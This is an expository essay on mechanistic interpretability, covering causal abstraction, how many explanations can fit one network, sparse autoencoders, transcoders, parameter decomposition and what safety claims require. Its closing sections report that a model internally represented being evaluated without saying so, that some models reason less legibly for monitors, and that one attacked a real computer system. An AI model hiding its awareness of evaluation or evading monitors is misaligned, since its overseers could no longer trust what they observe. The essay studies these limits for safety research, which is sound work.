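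The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture.

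The trained network still looked disorderly when Kumar and colleagues examined the combinations of neurons that varied most, instead of single neurons, and when they moved the weights in random directions. These tests don't rule out a more complicated translation that would make the network look orderly.

The comparison is good evidence that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ greatly inside, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The trained network had only one skull to learn from, so its task did not reward learning how skulls can vary, whereas a language model's training data includes the same concept in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data might unify the pieces.

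Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as evidence of separate mechanisms for addition, but a shared mechanism could also fail if it received the wrong numbers. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly, which could be because its mechanisms had merged or because it had learned more cases.

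In an experiment by Shai and colleagues, small transformers encoded separate beliefs about independent processes even when they had room to encode a joint one. This gives some support to the "factored" half of the ideal, but the experiment didn't test whether a network reuses one mechanism in different contexts.

### The wrong level of description

Neurons may appear disordered only because researchers are looking at the wrong level. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated this problem in 2017 by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that engineers fully understand. They simulated the chip running video games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, then disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the others.

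These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for addition, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The games are programs, and their variables and subroutines don't correspond to particular transistors. Neurons that look like a jumble of heuristics might similarly be low-level parts of an orderly program.

The analogy shows that low-level disorder isn't evidence against a program, but it isn't evidence for one either. We know the microprocessor runs programs because people wrote them. For a neural network, somebody has to find a higher-level description and show that it predicts more of the network's behavior, using less information, than the low-level description does. Researchers have done this for modular addition and, with the helix, partly for ordinary arithmetic, but nobody has done it for the trained skull network.

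### Evidence that could separate the views

When a network is tested on unusual inputs, it is more useful to check whether its errors follow from a proposed algorithm than to count them. Narrow rules should fail where training examples are rare, while a general algorithm should keep working. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models struggled with unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. But a large enough set of rules can cover every input, as in the trained skull network, and a general method can also fail. For example, the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing nested lists breaks down when the list is long.

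Researchers can also measure how much more accurate a description becomes as it gets longer. If a network runs a short program, the first few lines should explain nearly all of its behavior, as in the three-line program for finding the most frequent symbol. If it relies on heuristics, accuracy should improve gradually as the description adds more of them. In Naganna and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred neurons per layer were nearly enough for addition and subtraction, while performance on multiplication and division rose more slowly as neurons were added. This could mean that multiplication and division rely on more separate rules. But the number of neurons is a poor measure of description length, because one formula can describe many neurons.

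Another useful question is whether heuristics merge during training, much as memorised answers give way to a general method in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a change of mechanism in Pythia-6.9B between training steps 23,000 and 143,000 and found only gradual development. At each checkpoint, the heuristic neurons that remained at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposes similarly investigating whether Othello-GPT's rules would give way to something more general.

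A method from November 2026 may make such tests easier. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for activations that were easy to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular hidden neurons. On division modulo 97, a transformer typically reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone. The step count doesn't include the computation used to train the second network.

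Nobody has yet shown that this method merges the heuristics in a language model. If it reduced the number of separate arithmetic rules without lowering accuracy, we would know that the model hadn't needed so many.

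## How a claimed computation is tested, and why several can pass

A researcher who claims that a network runs one algorithm rather than another, or rather than many heuristics, needs a definition of running an algorithm. Under the definition supplied by causal abstraction, a network runs a simpler algorithm when interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that many interpretability methods, including ablation and activation patching, are special cases of causal abstraction.

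### A test worked by hand

The test starts with a high-level algorithm, written as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. The researcher then chooses an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In the simplest case, the map assigns each variable its own group of neurons, specifies which value each pattern of activations in that group stands for, and ignores the remaining neurons.

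The next step is an interchange intervention, which applies activation patching to the network and the algorithm together. Researchers run both on one input (the base), but set a group of neurons and the matching variable in the algorithm to the values they have on another input (the source). Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

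The hidden neurons of the four-bit parity network compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s−1), ReLU(s−2) and ReLU(s−3), where s is the number of ones. One candidate algorithm stores the count of ones in a variable C and outputs 1 if C is odd. Another uses three XOR gates, with variables P = x₁⊕x₂ and Q = x₃⊕x₄. The table shows one swap for each, with C or P aligned with all four neurons:

| | Swapping C | Swapping P |
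|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0110 | 0010 |
| Source input | 1011 | 1000 |
| Neurons before the swap | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Neurons after the swap | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Network's output after the swap | 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm's output after the swap | C = 3, so 1 | P = 1, Q = 1, so 0 |

The counting algorithm matches the network on this swap and on all 256 pairs of inputs. The XOR gates match on only half of the pairs, no better than guessing. Aligning P with fewer neurons wouldn't fix the mismatch in the table, because the inputs 0010 and 1000 give identical activations, so the hidden layer doesn't encode which bit was on.

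But an algorithm that stores only the parity and copies it to the output also scores 100%, with the same four neurons. Swapping a whole layer makes the output follow the source input regardless of the mechanism, so this test can't distinguish counting from storing only the parity.

Algorithms with several variables are easier to test. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has one variable for each pair, which records whether the pair matches. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which allow 6,561 swaps of each variable alone and 531,441 swaps of both at once. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that matches the algorithm on all of these swaps.

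### Rotating the neurons first

A correct algorithm can fail if the researcher looks at single neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Suppose the algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ separately and the researcher aligns x₁ with h₁. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), replacing the base's x₁ with the source's should give "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

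The two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the network's activations that makes the effects of swaps in the network match those in the algorithm. On a network trained for hierarchical equality, it reached 100% interchange accuracy with the two-variable algorithm.

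It also reached 100% on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The aligned variable recorded whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the aligned directions stored the identities of the two words separately. The model uses this information, but it had not yet computed the relation there, despite the perfect score.

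### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two bits, A and B.

They first deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

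They also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. A network of this depth could in principle implement 56 different formulas for XOR, and they tested two:

- (A OR B) AND (A NAND B)
- (NOT A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)

Both formulas achieved perfect interchange accuracy, with 159 different alignments in total. These 159 are more worrying than the 45,543 interpretations because they passed tests that intervened on the network, whereas the interpretations only had to fit its activations.

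As the hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR has only four inputs, which leaves few experiments for telling explanations apart. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. More complicated inputs don't remove the problem by themselves. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

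### Fitting any algorithm to almost any network

A rotation is a fairly simple alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

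- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output on every input.

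The parity network fails the second condition, so no map could make the XOR gates fit it. If training had left its input weights at 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.04 instead of exactly 1, its outputs would still be within 0.07 of the correct answers, but all 16 inputs would produce different activations.

A map could then give the XOR gates a perfect score. It translates the four activations into four new numbers, one for P, one for Q and two spare, and each number alone identifies the whole input. Copying the number for P from a run on 1000 into a run on 0010 gives a combination that no real input produces. The map can translate such combinations back into any activations that it hasn't already used. We can therefore choose activations that make the network output 0, as the XOR gates require, such as values very close to those for the input 1100, but then the map itself is combining P with Q.

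The proof uses the same trick for every algorithm. Since activations are real numbers, unused ones never run out.

### What the maps learned in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map. The simplest used single neurons, the next used rotations, and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

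On hierarchical equality, rotations matched the two-variable algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop with rotations may not show where the network stores the two variables. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights. However, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that stores the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

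They also tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, where the model must finish a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps gave perfect scores even for models with random weights, at every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

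These random networks don't meet the theorem's last condition because they can't do the task. Training the map made up for this, so a high score could reflect what the map had learned.

### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers had a similar dispute about what physical objects compute. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states at the first and third moments "A" and at the second and fourth "B". Under this labelling, the rock has run the automaton.

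David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also support counterfactuals, so the rock would still have to move to a state corresponding to B if it had been in a different state corresponding to A. Labelling the states from a single history doesn't guarantee this.

Interchange interventions test counterfactuals of this kind, but causal abstraction can still be trivial. Chalmers also found that counterfactuals alone were not enough, because an object with a dial, a record of all its inputs, and the right outputs would still implement too many automata. The theorem about alignment maps relies on similar conditions. If different inputs always produce different activations, each layer is in effect a record of the input.

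Chalmers's solution was to require that a computation's state have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. This would rule out maps that mix all the neurons in a layer. But it would also rule out most computation in superposition, as well as the rotation in the AND network, where both variables share both neurons. For neural networks, we need a restriction that allows some kinds of mixing but not others.

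### Restricting the map

Most researchers allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training, as it should in a good test. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map can supply part of the answer.

Linear maps have other problems. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues reported cases in 2024 where swapping a direction in activation space changed the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that these cases may be artefacts of how the researchers evaluated the method.

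Linear maps can also miss real variables. They can isolate a circle or a curve that has its own subspace, but they can't separate the symbols on Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks, because one activation holds many symbols in its digits. Linear maps also don't guarantee a unique explanation. The XOR network had 159 perfect alignments, even though all of them used groups of whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations.

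Another option is to allow any map but prefer simple ones. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores as training went on, whereas the random network needed a more complex map. The complexity needed for a good match therefore gives some information about the network, even though the best achievable score does not. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who train classifiers to read information from activations have debated the same trade-off for years without agreeing. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

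A map can also be tested on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences of the same kind but failed when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which is good evidence that the maps had partly memorised the names. This test is easy to apply because it doesn't require a measure of complexity, but a researcher still has to choose which changes to the inputs matter. A map that works for new names may fail for longer sentences, and a network may itself use different mechanisms for the two.

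### Requiring an explanation of every part

An alternative is to examine the network's parts before choosing an algorithm. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's syntax, which is its wiring diagram, from its semantics, the functions its parts compute. An explanation gives each part a human-readable description. The description based on the part's place in the diagram must agree with the one based on what the part does.

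They also require the description of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct that part's function to within a chosen error. "A mathematical function" accurately describes any neuron but fails this requirement. For the parity network, "outputs the number of ones minus two, or zero if that is negative" is enough to reconstruct the third hidden neuron. The description using three XOR gates fails because none of the gates corresponds to a part of the network.

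Many decompositions could still satisfy these requirements, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest total description. The total includes the wiring, the function of each part, and whatever is needed to interpret those functions. The contrived map for the XOR gates has a long list of special cases, which counts against it by this standard.

This makes the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity explicit, but the trade-off remains partly subjective, because how hard an explanation is to interpret depends on what the reader already finds easy to understand. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of length that favours structures we expect to be readable, such as sparse ones. They acknowledge that this choice relies on the hope that the network's important behaviour can be understood at all.

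The allowed error also creates a practical difficulty. If every part matches exactly, the whole does too, but small errors in many parts can grow when the parts feed into one another. Gauderis and colleagues leave a scalable search for such decompositions to future work.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask the narrower question of whether two networks share an interpretation. Their approach does not require stating what that interpretation is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

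To approximate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then compare the first network's activations with those of one of its variants and those of the second network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer to the first network only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, and the same holds when the two networks swap roles, the score is 0.

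This score separated sorting from counting in their hand-built transformers. They also applied it to language models on the indirect-object task, where earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

Another experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens, and clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Predicting these tokens may depend mostly on grammar, so the result is plausible, but nobody knows the correct answer.

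The method could save work, because an explanation of a small model would also apply to an equivalent large one. But it doesn't test whether that explanation is right. It also has two of the earlier problems. A researcher must already know which components matter before making the variants, and the method compares activations by searching for linear transformations between them. Two networks that run the same algorithm could therefore look different if their encodings of a variable are related non-linearly.

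### Several correct descriptions

Some of the explanations that pass these tests are compatible. In the parity network, the variable that stores the count and the variable that stores the parity both score 100%, and we can turn the count into the parity by merging 0, 2 and 4 into one value and 1 and 3 into another. *Causal Abstraction* shows that every alignment of this kind combines three simplifications: ignoring variables, merging variables and merging values.

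The paper applies them to bubble sort, which sorts a list by making repeated passes and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. One description includes every comparison, a shorter one gives only the list after each pass, and the shortest gives only the sorted result. All three are correct, and each is useful for different questions. The more detailed descriptions predict the effects of more interventions.

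The two formulas for XOR are different, because neither is a simplified version of the other. One response is that the difference may not matter if both predict the network's behaviour and help us control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same motions in different terms. Chalmers accepted that an object can implement more than one computation, and objected only to the claim that it implements every computation.

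This response works only when the two explanations make the same predictions. In Drori's experiment, for example, the two rules for choosing a pronoun agreed on the sentences used for pruning but not on sentences with two names of the same gender.

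## How the chosen model shapes interpretability tools and safety claims

Researchers use tools that each produce one kind of description, so choosing a tool means accepting a model of computation before looking at the network. For example, a tool that outputs lists of features will describe even a rotation as a list of features. Researchers rarely compare all the descriptions of a network that would pass a test.

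### Weights as a compiled program

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a trained network to a compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Compiling usually removes the names that programmers gave their variables, so a reverse engineer has to work out what each location in memory stands for. The main parallels are:

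| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| File of instructions | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

Comparing a neural network to software suggests a way to understand a function with too many possible inputs to check. People who reverse-engineer software study the code instead of going through inputs one at a time, because the code is a finite description that covers every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, though a very long one.

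On this view, the central task is to find the variables. We can't make much sense of a weight until we know what the activations it connects represent, just as we can't make much sense of the instruction y = x + 5 until we know what x and y stand for. Olah considers finding the variables more important than dividing a network into modules. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, but it would be far harder to read if its memory didn't divide into meaningful variables.

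Software usually has source code that identifies its variables, but a trained network has none, and its activations may not divide as neatly into variables. Olah saw some reason for optimism because activation functions operate on single neurons, which might encourage networks to store one feature per neuron. Processors similarly encourage programs to store one thing per byte by operating on whole bytes. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition became the usual explanation.

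### Looking for the variables

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that copies an activation vector h through a much wider layer:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

Here φ is a function such as ReLU, f lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the copy of h. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ while keeping most entries of f at zero. Anyone using the tool therefore assumes that each activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a long, fixed list, but doesn't need to assume anything about how the network computes those features.

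A transcoder has the same form but takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again with few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, so the direct connection between an earlier and a later feature is a single number, the inner product of the earlier feature's write direction and the later feature's read direction. Tracing the same influence through the original MLP would require approximating its non-linear neurons.

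An attribution graph shows these connections for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and each edge's weight is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, so an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3 give a weight of 0.6. Researchers keep the edges that contribute most to a chosen output. To make the contributions add up, they usually hold the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt and add nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

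### Splitting up the instructions

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. The largest published test is in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who took apart a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each the product of two vectors, u and v. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a part as a mechanism that reads and writes. Given an activation x, it contributes

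g × (v·x) × u,

where v is the direction it reads, u is the direction it writes, and g indicates how far the network needs this part on this input. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

The objective is to find simple parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any input. The network must also give nearly the same output when the researcher removes the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, in any combination. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one changes the output by 5, so the method should count both as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues can't try every combination, so they train on random ones and on others that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

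About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (about 2%) at each token. The prediction loss was 2.72 with all the parts present, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the needed parts it was 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition tolerated 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations fairly well, diverging from the original predictions by 0.83, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but these figures show that this one can fail badly on combinations that a short search misses.

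Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active parts, their method preserved the model's predictions better. However, they had trained it to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When both were trained on the same objective, their method no longer had an advantage, although the transcoders adapted more narrowly to their training objective.

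The results for attention are more distinctive because the parts typically span several heads. For example, one part of a query matrix responds to some forms of "to be", and combines with a part of a key matrix to detect the word "it" followed by one of those forms. Editing the parts by hand also changed how the model predicts emotions.

The method still depends on the network being modular, meaning that different inputs use different parts of it. It would not decompose a computation that used all the weights a little on every input. Susceptibilities also start from the weights, but they measure how existing components respond rather than dividing the weights into new components.

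| Tool | Assumed model | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sums of a few feature directions | Cuts one curve into many features |
| Transcoder | An MLP is a collection of simple detectors, few of them active | Gets the right output by different steps |
| Attribution graph | Features add to one another while attention stays fixed | Omits the reasons for the attention pattern |
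| Parameter decomposition | Weights are sums of simple parts, few of them needed at a time | Treats a part as unneeded because nobody tried the removal that exposes it |

### The right output by different steps

A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well gives at least some information about what they contain. A transcoder replaces a computation, so it can match the original's outputs through different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input using two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).

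When the training inputs were random, a transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical copies of one point, p, which has a 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a new feature that detects p and outputs p:

p × ReLU(λp·x − b).

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives p·x = 3, so the ReLU outputs 1 and the feature outputs p, which is correct. The transcoder does this with one active feature, while the original layer uses three active neurons. The penalty on active features therefore favours memorising p, even though the original layer did not memorise it.

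A small change to the input exposes the difference. This table shows the first three outputs of the original layer and of the memorised feature:

| | Input p | First input lowered to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Memorised feature | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Each output of the original layer depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder all three inputs affect all three outputs. An attribution graph for p would therefore show connections that don't exist in the layer.

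Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty. One remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. At p, the first three rows and columns of the layer's Jacobian have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while those of the memorised feature's Jacobian have 1s everywhere. Penalising this mismatch removed the feature in this toy model.

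Olah presents the remedy as preliminary. A transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian while barely being active. If the original network has superposition, matching its Jacobian exactly may not be desirable, because that Jacobian would include interference.

An ordinary transcoder is also limited in how far it can depart from the model's algorithm, because it replaces one MLP at a time and has to reproduce the true activations after each one. Similarly, two sorting programs that had the same contents in memory after every step would probably be using the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom because their features can write to several layers at once. In a Boolean toy model, they can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps.

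### Rewording a sentence

The toy model shows that a replacement can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens in language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for evidence by paraphrasing sentences. They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If the sets share 10 features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

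The table gives the average overlap across layers for the mildest change, which replaced one word with a synonym, and for the largest, in which a language model rephrased the whole sentence:

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
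| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

The paraphrases were adversarial, so ordinary rewording may reduce the overlap less. The figures are upper bounds on the worst-case overlap, since a more thorough search might find paraphrases that lower it further.

A change in the features doesn't prove that the tool is unfaithful, because the model's own computation may have changed. In the experiments, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff therefore also compared each tool directly with the computation it replaces. They used verification software to calculate a guaranteed limit on the difference between the two over a whole region of activations around a sentence, including the activations for its paraphrases.

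For the autoencoder in layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical guaranteed limit on the gap was below 1 for every number in the residual stream, which is about how much paraphrases changed the model's own activations. The gap grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders. The software's limits might have been too cautious, but the largest differences the researchers found also grew. This is better evidence of unfaithfulness than the overlap figures. The software checks each layer separately, so it doesn't yet give a guarantee for a whole model.

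Training an autoencoder to narrow the gap worked well, but a paraphrase could still change most of its top features. Ladner and Althoff attribute this sensitivity mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

Researchers disagree about whether these problems come from immature tools or from a wrong underlying model. They often frame the disagreement using the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, a shared view of what a field studies and what counts as solving a problem. Many call interpretability pre-paradigmatic. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argued in 2025 that it does have a paradigm, but that the work based on superposition had reached a crisis and parameter decomposition might come next.

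Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the first interpretability circuits, raised a different challenge in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and should return to studying neurons directly. One famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated, but Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", so the text it ends up responding to looks arbitrary only to someone who hasn't seen the intermediate steps.

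In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. If this is right, splitting neurons by sign leaves few mixed features for a sparse autoencoder to separate.

Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the definition was too loose and that several of the examples still looked like mixtures. Readable neurons also wouldn't guarantee readable connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain very few single weights in dense models, although those models were much smaller and the standard was stricter. Cammarata's evidence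 is a good reason to check the neurons before training a replacement, but it is mostly about what neurons represent and less about the steps that combine them.

### What different safety claims require

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses detecting unsafe cognition and predicting behaviour in novel situations as separate uses of interpretability. An imperfect tool may be good enough for one but not the other.

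Finding a mechanism needs the weakest assumptions. False leads waste time, but a finding confirmed by other methods stands even if the tool missed much else. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic researchers used a tool that translates activations into text and found cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

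To show that a model has no mechanism for some dangerous behaviour, a researcher needs a complete inventory of the model's mechanisms. A replacement model's average error can't show that the inventory is complete. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one token in a million, and the replacement's loss on that token is 10 too high. This raises the average loss by only 0.00001, far less than the 0.23 gap that remained in the parameter decomposition when only the needed parts were active.

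Even a complete list of a network's readable parts might not reveal a harmful plan, because the way the parts combine also matters. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* illustrates Nanda's concern with the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a harmful plan only when a neuron for socks is also active. Labelling both neurons correctly wouldn't reveal the plan. A researcher who searches only for linear features could also miss a mechanism stored in some other form. A claim that a mechanism is absent therefore depends much more on the assumed model of computation than a claim that one has been found.

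To predict behaviour on new inputs, a researcher also has to know which mechanisms will be active, how they will combine, and whether the description still holds outside the data used to derive it. The memorised feature in Olah's toy model, for example, gives correct outputs on p and wrong ones nearby. Narrow predictions are easier. Gao and colleagues made predictions about long nested lists, and Gurnee and colleagues made predictions about "@@" and line breaks. Each team relied on one well-understood mechanism and did not need to know everything else the model did.

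The range of inputs a prediction covers also depends on the kind of description. A short RASP program covers inputs of any length, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt until someone shows that the same mechanism operates on others. If a network uses thousands of heuristics, a researcher may have to work out case by case which ones apply.

### From mechanisms to text

The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). That team had aimed to decompose models fully and describe how the components interact, but now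 prioritizes safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Another is that the work has become urgent, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Investigators also need to know what a model represented internally when it did something unwanted, such as attacking a real computer system.

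Translating activations into text has been easier. Besides natural language autoencoders, Anthropic uses the J-lens, which reads out concepts with one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a map to each group and combining the maps with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The new version more reliably finds intermediate values in a model's reasoning, such as an unstated step.

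These tools require fewer assumptions about computation than transcoders, because they don't model the steps between one activation and the next. They still require that the important contents of an activation can be put into words, and the J-lens also requires that a linear map can find them. In terms of Olah's comparison, using these tools is like printing the contents of a program's memory while it runs, without reading its instructions. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
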